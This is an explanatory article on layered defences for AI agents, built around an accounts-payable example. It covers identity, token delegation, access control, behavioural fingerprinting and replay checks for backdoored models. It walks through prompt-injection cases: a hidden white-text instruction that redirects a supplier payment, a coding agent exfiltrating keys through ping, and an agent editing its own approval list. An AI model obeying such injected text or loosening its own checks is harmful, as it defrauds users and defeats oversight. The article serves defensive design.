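# Layered defences for AI agents: identity, attribute-based access control, tool governance and anomaly detection

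## How agents act through tools, and why defences are layered

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that can act. A person gives it a task in ordinary language. The model then picks a step, requests a tool such as a mailbox search or a payment system, reads the result and picks the next step. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes this pattern as a model calling tools in a loop on a user's behalf. A layered defence puts controls at several points along that loop, so that one control may stop an attack or mistake that another misses.

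A model without tools can only suggest steps, and the user has to open the calendar, find the document or send the email (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). With tools, the model can carry out those steps itself. Anyone who can influence its output can then influence a bank account or a file system, often with nobody watching.

### The path of one tool call

A company might run an agent in its accounts-payable office, which pays suppliers' bills. The agent works for one clerk and has tools to read the invoice mailbox, look up a supplier, edit a supplier's record and schedule a payment. The company lets the agent pay only suppliers already on file and requires the clerk to approve any invoice above €10,000. Each morning the clerk types "process the new invoices" and turns to other work.

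The agent software, the program that surrounds the model, puts the clerk's request and a description of each tool into the model's input. The model responds with a structured request containing the name of the mail tool and its arguments. Nothing happens outside the model until the agent software parses this request and sends it to the server that hosts the tool. The server fetches the emails, and the agent software adds their text to the model's input. The model then requests a supplier lookup, followed by a payment with a supplier number, an amount and a date. The payment server sends the order to the bank, which transfers the money.

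*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separates retrieval tools, which collect information, from execution tools, which change something. The accounts agent uses retrieval tools to read mail and look up a supplier, and execution tools to edit a record and schedule a payment. Almost any agent worth deploying has both kinds. The distinction matters for security because text written by outsiders reaches the agent through its retrieval tools, and the agent can then do damage with its execution tools.

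Most of this traffic can run over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for discovering and calling tools. Anthropic introduced it in 2024 and later donated it to the Agentic AI Foundation, a subsidiary of the Linux Foundation, according to TechTarget's *Stateless MCP seen as step forward for enterprise AI*. When the MCP project released the current version in July, it reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

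Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that covers tool calls, defines one message for listing a server's tools and another for calling a tool by name with arguments. Each tool comes with a plain-language description and a schema that formally specifies the arguments it accepts. The model chooses tools largely from these descriptions. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) divides the work among a host, clients and servers. The host is the agent software, which keeps the whole conversation and enforces consent and security policy. Each client runs inside the host and connects to exactly one server. The servers run the tools and receive only the context they need.

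That last rule protects the clerk's privacy, but it also limits what the payment server can check. The server receives a supplier number, an amount and a date. It does not receive the email, so it cannot check whether the clerk's request or a stranger's sentence led to the payment. It may not even receive the clerk's identity, because, as Schneider points out in *Why MCP security is different*, the protocol does not inherently carry the user's identity from the host to the server. The current version lets a server vary its list of tools according to the authorisation sent with each request, so a company can narrow this gap by issuing credentials per user, but it has to set this up itself.

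The specification leaves much else to the implementer. It requires servers to validate inputs, control access and limit the rate of calls, but does not specify how. It recommends, but does not require, that a human always be able to deny a tool call. The July version makes outside control easier by putting the tool's name in a header of the web request, where a gateway between the agent and server can read it and refuse the call without parsing the rest.

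Some companies split work among several agents, whose messages to one another add a step between the original input and the final action. For example, one agent might read invoices while another has the payment tool. The invoice agent sends "pay €8,400 to supplier 117", and the payment agent receives this message with no record of the email it came from. If the payment agent has authority that the invoice agent lacks, anyone who can manipulate the invoice agent can use that authority. Kim and colleagues single out access control between sub-agents for this reason.

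### The malicious invoice and its relatives

The company receives an email that appears to come from a furniture supplier it has used for years. The email contains an invoice for €8,400 and, in white text on a white background, a message saying that the supplier has changed banks and that its record should be updated to the account below before payment. If the model follows this instruction, it requests an edit to the supplier's record and then a payment. Both requests are well formed. The supplier is on file and the amount is under €10,000, so neither of the company's limits blocks them, and the money goes to the attacker.

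This is indirect prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions hidden in content it reads as if its user had given them. The attacker needs no access to the agent, only an email address. In a March blog post, the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) explained that this happens because language models follow instructions in content and cannot reliably tell the user's from an attacker's. Training a model to ignore all instructions in the content it reads would not solve the problem, because agents need some of them. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an agent that must summarise an entry in a bug tracker, finds that the entry depends on another, and sensibly summarises both. Similarly, an accounts agent would do its job less well if it ignored a genuine supplier's request to "please quote order number 4471".

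A related attack contains no instructions, so a filter that searches for hidden commands will not detect it. The attacker prints a false account number on an invoice in plain black type, and the agent copies it into the record as it would any other number. Kim and colleagues class this as malicious data injection and list attacker-supplied financial values among their examples.

In both versions, the agent has access to the payment system and the attacker does not. Security engineers call a program in this position a confused deputy, because someone without its legitimate authority misuses that authority. The problem is older than language models. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes a variant in which a malicious client exploits an intermediary server to obtain authorisation codes for somebody else's service without that user's proper consent.

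Other attackers steal an agent's credentials instead of tricking the agent into using them. Kim and colleagues report that many agent frameworks guide developers to keep passwords and access keys in unencrypted settings. Christodorescu and colleagues describe how a malicious prompt on a web page led Devin, a coding agent, to send such secrets to an attacker's server. A thief with the accounts agent's key to the payment server can schedule payments directly. Controls inside the agent software can't stop these payments, because the call never passes through that software.

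The tools themselves may be malicious. An attacker can write instructions into a tool's name or description, which the model reads before it reads any data for its task, or hide harmful code in the tool's implementation. A tool can also be safe at first and become harmful later, since the protocol allows a server's list of tools to change. Labels offer little protection, because a server can declare a tool read-only and still delete the user's files, as the maintainers' post acknowledges.

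Finally, the agent can do harm without an attacker. It might misread €840 as €8,400 or pay the same bill twice. Attackers can also exploit a model's errors. Language models that write code sometimes invent the names of software packages, and Kim and colleagues describe attackers who register malicious packages under the names that models invent most often.

### Principles from older computer security

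The layered approach is generally called defence in depth. Fraunhofer's *Defence in Depth* collects official definitions, of which Oman's is the plainest. It describes several layers of security that guard against the failure of any single component. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a broader definition that includes people and operations as well as technology. By that definition, phoning the furniture supplier before anyone changes its bank details is as much a layer as any software, and quite possibly the best one the company has.

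Least privilege means that a program holds only the permissions its work requires, with everything else refused by default. If the accounts agent had no tool for editing supplier records, the hidden line in the invoice would have no effect, but the clerk would have to make such changes by hand. A developer can set the permissions for ordinary software once, but an agent's needs change with each request. In an example from Christodorescu and colleagues, a user asks an agent to comment on one entry in a bug tracker, so the agent needs to write in a single comment box. The user then asks for a summary of the same entry, and the agent now needs only to read it. A person or a program has to work out the right permissions from a request in English, when the model's input may already contain untrusted text.

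Zero trust ends the older practice of trusting anything inside the network. NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture* shifts protection from network segments to individual resources, because a machine's location is no longer a good guide to its safety. NIST's *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture* (2022) describes a system that evaluates each access request on the requester's identity and role, the condition of the device and the sensitivity of the resource. An accounts agent on the company's own server faces the same checks as an outsider. Few organisations apply this throughout. SecurityWeek reports NIST's warning that full adoption would take a "wholesale replacement of technology", and that organisations should expect to run old and new systems side by side.

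All three ideas need a point where a person or program can refuse an action, classically called a reference monitor. CSF Tools' *AC-25*, which reproduces an entry in NIST's catalogue of security controls, specifies a check that is tamperproof, always invoked and small enough to analyse and test completely. The check in Amp, a coding agent, was not tamperproof, because Amp could edit the settings file that listed the commands it could run without approval. Christodorescu and colleagues describe how an injected prompt got the agent to add the attacker's commands to that list.

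A language model makes a poor reference monitor even when nobody can tamper with it, because it is too large to verify and its verdicts are probabilistic. Christodorescu and colleagues imagine one that correctly denies unauthorised access 99% of the time and note that attackers can exploit the other 1%. If attempts are independent, an attacker who sends 100 emails, which takes little effort, has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of getting at least one through. This is a reason to put fixed rules somewhere on the access path, though a model-based check can supplement them.

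### The argument for several layers

Designs for agents commonly combine five layers:

- Identity controls establish which agent is calling and on whose authority.
- Attribute-based access control allows the call, refuses it or asks a human, by rules over the caller, the action, the resource and the circumstances.
- Tool governance limits the agent to tools that someone has reviewed and approved.
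- Guardrails inspect content and proposed actions, and can block them.
- Anomaly detection flags behaviour that departs from a recorded baseline.

The case for having all five layers rests on three premises: every control can fail, different controls fail in different ways, and an attack must defeat every control in its path to succeed. If all three hold, an attack built to beat one layer will usually meet another that it was not built to beat.

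Every control almost certainly fails somewhere. Kim and colleagues find in their survey that attackers who adapt to a model-based detector often get past it, while hand-written rules take much labour and generalise poorly. People who receive too many approval requests tire and approve them without proper review. Access settings are complicated enough that even technical users grant too much access.

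The idea that different controls fail in different ways is only an assumption until someone tests it. If two filters each miss one attack in ten, together they will miss one in a hundred only if their misses are independent, and the same wording may well get past both.

An attack may not have to defeat every control, because attackers look for routes with fewer of them. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked for human approval before many commands that could send data to unknown addresses, but its developers had exempted `ping`, a small utility that tests whether another machine is reachable. In the attack that Christodorescu and colleagues describe, a prompt hidden in a code file told the agent to read secret keys and pass them to `ping` as part of an address. The routine lookup of that address carried the keys to the attacker's server without triggering the approval step. The accounts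 agent has a similar gap, because its €10,000 limit applies to the payment tool and the decisive change happens in the supplier's record. An engineer can find such gaps by tracing every route from the model to the bank. It is harder to establish whether the controls on those routes fail together, which requires testing them with attacks designed against the whole set.

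## Cryptographic identity and delegated authority

A payment server must establish which program sent a call, and on whose behalf, before it can apply any rule to the call. Cryptographic identity ties an agent's name to a key, which the agent can use to prove that the name is its own. Delegation adds the name of the person whose authority the agent is using.

*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites a survey by the software company Gravitee in which 21.9% of organisations gave agents their own identities, while 45.6% ran them on shared access keys. If an accounts agent shares a key with a reporting tool and a backup script, a payment server can't distinguish their requests, and nobody can cancel the agent's access without cutting off the other two programs.

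### How an agent proves who it is

A key pair consists of a private key, which the agent keeps secret, and a public key, which it can give to anyone. The agent signs messages with the private key. Others can use the public key to check a signature but not to produce one. An issuer that the payment server already trusts links the key pair to a name by signing a credential, a short statement containing the agent's name, its public key and an expiry date.

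When the agent connects, the payment server sends it a challenge, a random number the server has not used before. The agent signs the number and returns the signature along with its credential. The server checks the issuer's signature and the expiry date, then uses the public key in the credential to check the agent's signature on the challenge. An eavesdropper cannot reuse a signature recorded from an earlier exchange because the number is different each time. Software usually handles these steps through mutual TLS, a two-way version of the protocol that secures web traffic.

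It is harder to establish, before issuing the accounts agent's credential, that the program requesting it really is the accounts agent. A password stored next to the program could be stolen. SPIFFE, a standard for naming running software, avoids this risk. Otsuka and colleagues describe how its reference implementation, SPIRE, runs a small program on each machine to inspect the requesting process. It checks the user account the process runs under, the fingerprint of the software package it started from and details of the cloud machine. If these match what an administrator registered for the accounts agent, SPIRE issues a short-lived credential. The process can renew the credential before it expires by passing the same inspection, so rotation needs no human and no long-lived secret has to be kept in a settings file.

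The payments company Block runs SPIFFE, a standard for identifying software, in production together with OAuth, a standard for granting access. This approach is probably the most mature part of agent identity, but it only identifies a running process. SPIFFE's inspection of that process does not cover the emails the agent reads after it starts, and the credential does not name the person the agent is acting for.

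### From the clerk to the agent to a sub-agent

OAuth lets a program use a service on a person's behalf. The company's authorisation server issues the program an access token, a string that carries a limited set of permissions. The easiest way to connect an agent is to give it the clerk's token. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) calls this kind of arrangement impersonation, because the service can't distinguish the program from the person. If the agent scheduled a payment at 9:20 while the clerk was on the phone, the payment log would show that she scheduled it. Under delegation, the agent keeps its own identity and the token identifies both the agent and the clerk.

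The agent gets such a token by exchange. It sends the authorisation server the clerk's token and its own, and specifies the service it needs to call and the permissions it needs. The server validates both tokens and issues a new one, in which the `sub` field identifies the clerk and the `act` field identifies the agent. The standard doesn't require the server to include both identities, so the company has to configure it to do so.

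If the company splits the work between an invoice agent and a payment agent, one invoice from supplier 117 could produce this chain:

| Holder | Names in the token | Permitted actions | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk | Clerk | Read invoices, edit supplier records, schedule and approve any payment | Working day |
| Invoice agent | Clerk, invoice agent | Read invoices, edit supplier records, schedule payments up to €10,000 | One hour |
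| Payment agent | Clerk, payment agent, invoice agent | Schedule one payment of €8,400 to supplier 117 | Five minutes |

Each holder's permissions are a subset of those of the holder above, a rule known as scope attenuation. Without it, an attacker who misled the invoice agent could make the payment agent send €90,000. With the token in the table, the worst a misled payment agent can do is send €8,400 to whatever account is in supplier 117's record.

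Token lifetimes should shrink as well. Jones and colleagues note that an exchange does not tightly link the new token to the old one, so if the clerk's token is cancelled at 9:10, the payment agent's token may keep working until it expires. Live revocation signals can stop it sooner where the services support them. In the standard's example, the new token lasts one minute.

The invoice agent has no authority over a €12,000 invoice, and by then the clerk has turned to other work. The OpenID Foundation, which maintains identity standards, has a procedure for getting her approval. The agent sends a request to the company's identity provider, which prompts the clerk on her phone and issues a token if she approves. Otsuka and colleagues argue that this procedure can't keep up with autonomous agents in general, but it should be manageable for an office with a few large invoices a day.

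The chain is hard to enforce because the token exchange standard leaves the meaning of each permission to the service that uses it. An authorisation server therefore has no general way to check that one service's "payments.write" is narrower than another's "accounts.manage". The record of who passed authority to whom is also weak. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) points out that a token may list earlier actors, but there are no common rules for preserving or validating that list across several exchanges. An earlier version of the draft, submitted to the IETF, the internet's main standards body, describes those earlier actors as "informational only". In the accounts office, the invoice agent's name in the last token can therefore help an investigation but does not prove that the agent took part.

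Prasad and colleagues propose six formats for the chain, which differ in how much of it they disclose and in whether the earlier steps are only declared or also verified. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a common layout with separate fields for the registered software, the person giving authority and the actor using it. Both proposals are drafts that expire before the end of the year unless renewed. A company can enforce its own chain internally, where it writes all the rules, but it can't yet expect an outside service to interpret that chain correctly.

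### Making a stolen token useless

An ordinary access token is a bearer token, which works for anyone who has a copy. *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (Fett, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) specifies a way to tie the token to its holder's key. Spring's *OAuth 2.0 DPoP-bound Access Tokens* explains that the authorisation server binds the token to the agent's public key when issuing it, and that the agent sends a short proof signed with its private key each time it uses the token. A thief who copies the token from a log can't produce this proof, so a payment server, for example, will refuse the request.

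Otsuka and colleagues think this matters more for agents than for people, because an agent's token tends to stay valid longer and pass through more intermediaries. The protection ends if the thief also gets the private key. A prompt like the one that led the coding agent Devin to send out its secrets could also be used to obtain a key file that the agent can read. A token vault keeps the credentials out of the agent's reach. The agent holds only a reference, and the vault either makes the call itself or returns a short-lived token for that one call.

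### Binding identity to each message

A SPIFFE credential identifies a workload, a login identifies whoever opened a session, and a DPoP-bound token identifies the holder of a key. None of them establishes who wrote the latest instruction, which becomes a problem when several people can address the same agent. If a clerk opens a session in a shared chat channel and a colleague types "she asked me to release the held payments", the session is still in the clerk's name.

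*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) ties identity to each message. Its gateway runs on a separate machine, and the agent has no credentials to read or change the gateway's rules. The user's software signs every message with a secret key shared with the gateway. The signature covers the user's name, the session, a fingerprint of the text, the time and a random number. The gateway rejects a message that is more than 300 seconds old, has a wrong signature or repeats a random number. It also ties the session to the first verified user, so the colleague's message would fail. Every tool call must include the identifier of the latest verified message. The gateway looks up that user, applies the rules for the user's role and the call's arguments, and allows or denies the call.

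A shared key makes this fast, but it also lets the gateway compute the same signature as the user. An outside auditor therefore can't tell from the gateway's records whether the user or the gateway's operator produced a given message. Signing with each user's own private key would fix that, but checks would be slower and there would be more keys to manage.

Kodathala tested 15 language models on eight attacks adapted from *Agents of Chaos*, a study in which 20 researchers spent two weeks probing live agents with access to email, chat and a command shell. He ran each attack five times per model and counted the attack as attempted if the model requested the dangerous tool at least once. Among the models that completed the tests for all eight attacks, one refused every attack and two refused only three. The most expensive model refused four. With the gateway in place, no attack reached a tool,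 whichever model he used.

That zero was almost guaranteed, as Kodathala acknowledges, because he registered the caller as a non-owner and the policy reserved the dangerous tools for owners. His comparison on nine cases from the same study is more informative. The full design blocked all nine, while rules on arguments without per-message identity blocked four. In the other five, the attacker posed as the owner and used a tool that the owner legitimately needs. Rules that don't distinguish callers must allow such a tool for everybody or nobody. A third configuration, with delegation tokens but no argument rules, blocked none. Kodathala reimplemented the logic of the competing designs instead of running their code, so the comparison is better evidence of what the components contribute than of how the products rank.

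He also ran a content-safety classifier on the eight attacks, and it flagged only four. The other four read like ordinary requests. The problem was who had sent them, and a classifier that sees only the text has little evidence of that.

The gateway took at most 0.03 milliseconds to make a decision, compared with 1.1 to 12.5 seconds for a model call, though a company would also have to count the network trip to a separate machine. The gateway protects only calls that pass through it, which is a bigger practical concern. In tests with two agent programs that still had their built-in shell, file and web tools, the model used those tools and never called the gateway. Kodathala's strongest remedy is to keep all the secrets on the gateway, so that a tool that bypasses it has nothing to log in with.

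### Controlling which agents may make contact

So far the caller has been the company's own agent, but the furniture supplier may soon have a billing agent that needs to contact it. *SAGA* (Syros, Suri and colleagues, 2025) lets each user decide which outside agents may make contact. Users register themselves and their agents with a central service, the Provider, which verifies that a human is behind each account. For each agent, the user writes a contact policy, such as "any email agent from this company may connect, with a budget of ten one-time keys". If several rules match, the most specific one applies.

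The billing agent would make contact in four steps:

1. It asks the Provider for the accounts agent's details. The Provider checks the contact policy, hands over one of the accounts agent's one-time public keys and reduces the billing agent's budget by one.
2. The two agents connect and check each other's certificates and registration.
3. Each derives the same secret by combining its own private key with the other's public key, a method called Diffie–Hellman key exchange.
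4. The accounts agent uses that secret to encrypt an access token containing an expiry time, a maximum number of requests and the billing agent's public key.

The billing agent attaches the token to each request and talks to the accounts agent directly. It returns to the Provider only when the token expires or its request limit runs out. For *m* requests and a limit of *Q* requests per token, the added delay is

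(round trip to the Provider + cryptographic work) × ⌈*m* / *Q*⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. Syros and colleagues measured the cryptographic work at about 7 milliseconds. With agents in Asia and Europe, a Provider on the US west coast and a limit of ten, the protocol added 0.165 seconds to tasks that took between 28 and 365 seconds, or less than 0.6% of even the shortest.

With a larger *Q*, agents contact the Provider less often, but an attacker who takes over an approved agent can make more requests. Syros and colleagues implemented eight kinds of attacker. The protocol stopped seven, including agents with expired tokens, agents using another agent's token and agents that the contact policy excluded. The eighth had a valid token, and the protocol let it continue until the token ran out. A hijacked billing agent could also continue until its token ran out, and could contact any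 other agent whose policy admits it.

Huang, Mehmood and colleagues (2025) object in *Fortifying the Agentic Web* that a central Provider limits how far the design can scale. The small measured delays are some evidence against this, but a test with many thousands of agents would be stronger evidence. Relying on one Provider may be a more serious problem, since every company has to trust it to apply the contact policies honestly, and Syros and colleagues have not designed a way for several Providers to work together.

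### Decentralised identifiers or existing enterprise systems

Decentralised identifiers (DIDs) are meant to work without such a central party. A DID is a name whose owner controls the keys behind it. Looking it up returns a document containing the owner's public keys. The document may be on a shared ledger or an ordinary website. A verifiable credential is a statement about the owner signed by an issuer, for instance that this agent sends invoices for the furniture supplier. The accounts agent's software can have the billing agent sign a challenge, check the issuer's signature on the credential and consult a list of withdrawn credentials. Neither company needs an account with the other's identity provider.

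*A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (Huang, Narajala and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest case for this approach. It argues that OAuth and older login standards assume one user or application with fairly fixed permissions, whereas agents create other agents, change tasks and deal with unknown parties from other companies. In one example, a temporary agent receives a credential that lasts 15 minutes, covers one action on one tool for one job, and limits where the agent may read its input and write its output. The proposed agent identity can also include a fingerprint of the model, so that a verifier can compare the declared model with the approved one.

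Much of this does not depend on decentralisation. An OAuth server can also issue a narrow token that lasts one minute, and comparing permissions across services remains a problem whether the agent's key is on a ledger or in a company directory. A verifier still has to decide which issuers to trust. To cut off a compromised agent everywhere at once, Huang and colleagues add a "logically centralized" session authority. Otsuka and colleagues observe that registries, trust rules and revocation lists all need coordinating bodies, even in systems described as decentralised.

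The case for extending existing systems is that the company already has a staff directory, a procedure for removing access when someone leaves and people who know how to run both. Otsuka and colleagues' survey rates SPIFFE, an existing enterprise system that identifies software, as the most mature option for authentication, although they argue that no relaxation or extension of identity systems built for humans will serve agents. Huang and colleagues also favour the existing approach inside a company. Their decision table rates a centralised system "high" for internal enterprise use and "low" for open networks of agents, with the ratings reversed for a decentralised one. This suggests that the accounts office should use SPIFFE and token exchange for its own agents. Verifiable credentials would justify their extra governance once agents from many suppliers start to call its systems and no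 single party can vouch for them all.

### A hijacked agent with a valid key

At 9:20 the invoice agent opens the email with the hidden instruction and requests a change to supplier 117's bank details. The agent is running from the registered software package, so SPIRE has renewed its credential. Its token names the clerk and permits edits to supplier records, and the agent signs a fresh DPoP proof. If the company uses aiAuthZ, the request quotes the clerk's verified message, "process the new invoices". The identity checks all work correctly, and the request passes them.

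The server can conclude from the valid signature that something with access to the invoice agent's private key made the request, that a trusted issuer had tied this key to the invoice agent's name, and that nobody has altered the signed parts since. The token also shows that the authorisation server granted the agent this kind of action under the clerk's authority. The signature does not show whether the clerk wanted the change, which text led the model to request it, or whether the new account belongs to the supplier. It also does not show whether the agent still has the model and instructions that the company approved. Checking that requires evidence about the agent's configuration and conduct.

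Narrowing the payment agent's token doesn't help here either. The token permits one payment of €8,400 to supplier 117, and the agent makes that payment, but the supplier's record now contains the attacker's account number. The excess authority was one step earlier, in the invoice agent's permission to edit supplier records. Under least privilege, the clerk's delegation would exclude that permission, so the server could identify the invoice agent by its valid signature and refuse the edit.

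Kodathala says his own design has the same limit. Per-message identity stops an attacker who is a different person from the user, but not an injected instruction that runs under the user's own authority. He tested the gateway on the banking tasks of AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, where the injected text acts with the user's identity. The gateway blocked all seven calls that the models directed at the attacker's goals, which he attributes to a list of known payees rather than to the signatures. The list also blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee, and the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 100% to 80%. Both models had resisted every attack in that test without any defence, so the gateway produced no measured reduction in successful attacks. In the accounts office, where supplier 117 is already on file, a known-payee rule would have to compare the account number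 with one that the company had confirmed some other way.

An agent's identity is still useful after someone notices the fraud. The log links the edit to one agent, one token and one morning's session, so the company can cancel that agent's credentials and review its other edits while the rest of the office keeps working. If several programs shared an access key, the company would first have to find out which one had made the change.

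## Behavioural identity and changes in the agent behind a credential

An administrator could replace the accounts agent's language model, rewrite its system prompt (the standing instructions sent with every request) and connect three new tools without changing its private key. The agent would still sign the payment server's challenge correctly, so the server would treat it as the same agent. SPIRE's inspection of the software package may also miss these changes, because the model often runs on an outside provider's machines and the agent can load its prompt, memory and tools after it starts.

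*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) describes an agent with a credential for writing code and running tests. The agent adds a web browser from a plugin marketplace, and the credential stays valid. Red Hat's *Auditing behavioral compliance* (2026) describes a similar problem among cooperating agents, where one can advertise a skill to the others and then do something else. Its AgentTrust tool looks for such mismatches by sending the agent synthetic requests and analysing records of its real ones.

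Behavioural identity is evidence from configuration and conduct that the agent behind a credential is still the one the company approved. Three sorts of evidence often go by this name:

- A configuration fingerprint is a hash, a short value computed from the agent's model, tools or settings. Any change to them almost certainly changes the hash.
- A conduct record is a signed log of what the agent did, or of how others rated its work.
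- An output test estimates whether the agent's outputs came from the declared model.

An identity can keep a good reputation after the agent that earned it has been replaced. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examines ERC-8004, a blockchain standard that attaches client feedback to an agent's identity and makes that identity a token its owner can transfer. A buyer could therefore acquire an identity with a good reputation and use it for a different model.

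### A four-part model of identity

Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, combine this evidence with keys and delegation:

| Part | Contents | What a verifier loses without it |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | Hashes of the model and its fine-tuning, version, configuration | Knowledge of which model the key's holder registered |
| Behavioural | Response time, refusal rate, test scores and similar measures over a period | Any sign that someone swapped the model after registration |
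| Cryptographic | A decentralised identifier and its keys | Proof that the fingerprint and record belong to this agent |
| Delegation and ownership | The responsible person, the permissions and their time limits | Someone to hold accountable, and a limit on authority |

The agent's key signs the other evidence, which ties that evidence to the agent's name. The algorithmic part provides a baseline for the behavioural measurements, and the delegation sets out which actions the agent's owner authorised.

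The behavioural part is needed because a registered hash cannot reveal a later swap on its own. The operator keeps the model's weights secret after registration, so nobody outside can recompute the hash from the running model. Ramil and colleagues instead infer a swap from conduct. They prove that their check will detect one if, for at least one monitored attribute *a*,

|observed value of *a* − baseline value of *a*| > *τ*ₐ,

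where *τ*ₐ is the tolerance for that attribute. An attacker who keeps every attribute within tolerance escapes. The proof therefore leaves open how many real swaps would shift a monitored attribute far enough, as Ramil and colleagues acknowledge, and they report no experiments that would answer this.

In the worked example, a trading agent normally responds in 200 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 15. The tolerance is three standard deviations, or 45 milliseconds, so a reading of 280 raises an alert and a reading of 230 does not. A slow network could also cause a reading of 280. If daily readings followed a normal distribution, each attribute would produce about one false alarm a year. Monitoring more attributes makes it harder for an attacker to avoid detection but adds false alarms.

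An agent can sign a false report about itself, and *AgentDID* (2026), a design for authenticating agents to one another, assumes that a compromised agent will do so. The accounts office should therefore measure response times and count refusals at the payment server or a gateway, instead of relying on the agent's own figures.

### Binding the credential to the tools

Zhou's capability binding makes a credential stop working when the agent's tools change. The issuer lists each permitted tool with its version, permissions and a hash of its source code, then hashes the whole list. The agent's certificate contains this hash along with the model's provider, name and version. When the agent asks for access, the verifier checks the certificate's chain of signatures, recomputes the hash from the agent's current tools, and checks for limits on the agent's authority and for revocation. If someone gives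 the accounts agent a tool for exporting supplier records, the hashes no longer match, and the payment server refuses the agent's calls until a person authorises a new certificate.

The hash leaves out memory, conversation and user instructions because they change constantly, and each change would invalidate the certificate. The certificate also has no separate field for the system prompt, so a company that regards an agent with a rewritten prompt as a different agent would have to add one.

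*Binding Agent ID* (2025) ties an agent to its owner and program code, but Zhou points out that the code stays the same when the agent discovers new tools while running. Hashing the tools covers this gap. With closed-source tools, however, capability binding hashes only the public name, version and interface, so the supplier can rewrite the tool's code without changing the hash.

Verifying a certificate takes about 0.1 milliseconds, and all the checks and logging add about 0.6 milliseconds to a tool call that normally takes 50 to 500 milliseconds. Reissuing certificates takes more work. An agent with ten tools that each change weekly needs about 520 certificate operations a year. These operations require very little computing, but someone has to review the changes, or the company has to approve ranges of versions in advance.

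### Replaying recorded steps

The certificate names the model the agent should be using. To test whether the agent uses it, a verifier reruns the declared model on a recorded input with the same settings and compares the outputs. The recorded input has to be genuine, so Zhou's design has the sender and receiver both sign a hash of each message in a log whose entries are chained together. A compromised payment agent can't later invent a different input, because it would need the invoice agent's signature.

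If an agent passes *n* replays on inputs drawn at random from its normal work, then with confidence 1 − *α* the share of that work on which it would fail is at most

*ε* = 1 − *α*^(1/*n*).

At 99% confidence, 50 successful replays put an upper limit of about 9% on the share, and 200 lower it to 2.3%. For an office with 1,000 invoices a month, 2.3% is 23 invoices, and a fraudster may need only one. Reducing the limit to one invoice in 1,000 would take about 4,600 replays.

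Zhou tested replay against backdoors, which make a model misbehave when its input contains a trigger. With three kinds of backdoor in three open models, replay detected about 99% of substitutions on average and at least 90% in every configuration. However, these backdoors were easy to detect because the original and backdoored models' outputs agreed at only 5.7% of character positions, compared with 11.4% for models from different providers. Zhou leaves open whether replay would detect a backdoor trained to be less conspicuous.

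In a separate test with five cooperating agents, the full design detected all seven staged attacks and raised no false alarms in 90 clean runs. OAuth and ordinary activity logging detected none, but the attacks closely matched what the design checks for. The certificate or log checks were enough to detect six of them. Replay caught the other, in which an agent returned the attacker's text without running its declared model. Excluding replay, the checks added about 10 milliseconds to a one-minute run. Replay takes roughly as much compute as the original model call.

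Replay also has to cover the whole chain. If the payment agent passes but nobody can replay the invoice agent, the replay confirms only that the payment agent correctly processed the message "pay €8,400 to supplier 117", which a substituted model could have written.

### Randomness in model output

A replay can differ from the original even when nobody has changed the model. Zhou ran nine models repeatedly on the same prompts at temperature zero, which removes deliberate randomness from word choice. Repeated outputs matched at 98.7% of character positions for Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 16.9% for Kimi K2.5. Even with the best threshold on this measure, the false alarm and missed-substitution rates across all nine models added up to 43% per comparison.

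Repeating the test helps only if the rule tolerates some failures. Zhou's formula assumes that every replay passes, but an honest agent with a 99% chance of passing each replay has about a 40% chance of failing at least one of 50.

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) attributes the variation to rounding in computer arithmetic. Because of rounding, adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and the order depends partly on how many other requests the server is handling. When two words are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the text then diverges. The paper cites a test in which one model produced 80 different outputs from 1,000 identical requests, with deliberate randomness switched off.

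Their method, Token-DiFR, avoids that divergence by not regenerating the answer. The verifier feeds the provider's finished text through a trusted copy of the model and works out which token, a word or part of one, the copy would have chosen at each position, given the provider's text up to that point. Both sides use the same random seed. Each candidate token *i* gets a value

*zᵢ* = *ℓᵢ* + *T gᵢ*,

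where *ℓᵢ* is the model's score for the token, *T* is the temperature and *gᵢ* is random noise fixed by the seed. The test measures the gap between the highest value and the value of the provider's token, then averages it over many positions. The gap is zero wherever the two agree, which happens for over 98% of tokens. With 300 tokens, the method separated a model from a compressed copy of itself almost perfectly.

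The 98% figure, which Zhou cites as evidence that regenerated outputs are nearly identical, measures agreement one token at a time, with the provider's own text restored before each comparison. This helps explain why Zhou's regenerated answers matched much less often.

A verifier can allow for the remaining noise by first measuring its range on several trusted machines and flagging only results outside that range. The more varied the approved hardware, the harder it is to detect a small change of settings. On fixed hardware, special software can make the arithmetic identical every time, so an equality check is enough.

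All these methods need a trusted copy of the model, which the accounts office won't have if it rents a closed one. It could instead compare a large sample of current outputs with a sample from the day it approved the model. This needs no access to the model's internals, but Karvonen and colleagues note that many different outputs can fit the same statistical pattern, which leaves a dishonest provider more room to cheat than a shared seed does.

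### Behavioural contracts

A company may care less about which model is running than about whether the agent still does its job acceptably. *Agent Behavioral Contracts* (Bhardwaj, 2026) specifies that job in four parts: preconditions for starting, invariants that must hold throughout, governance rules on actions, and recovery steps for failures. The accounts agent's contract might require a verified request from the clerk, an invoice number on every payment and a confirmed bank account. If an invoice number were missing, the agent would have to correct this before continuing.

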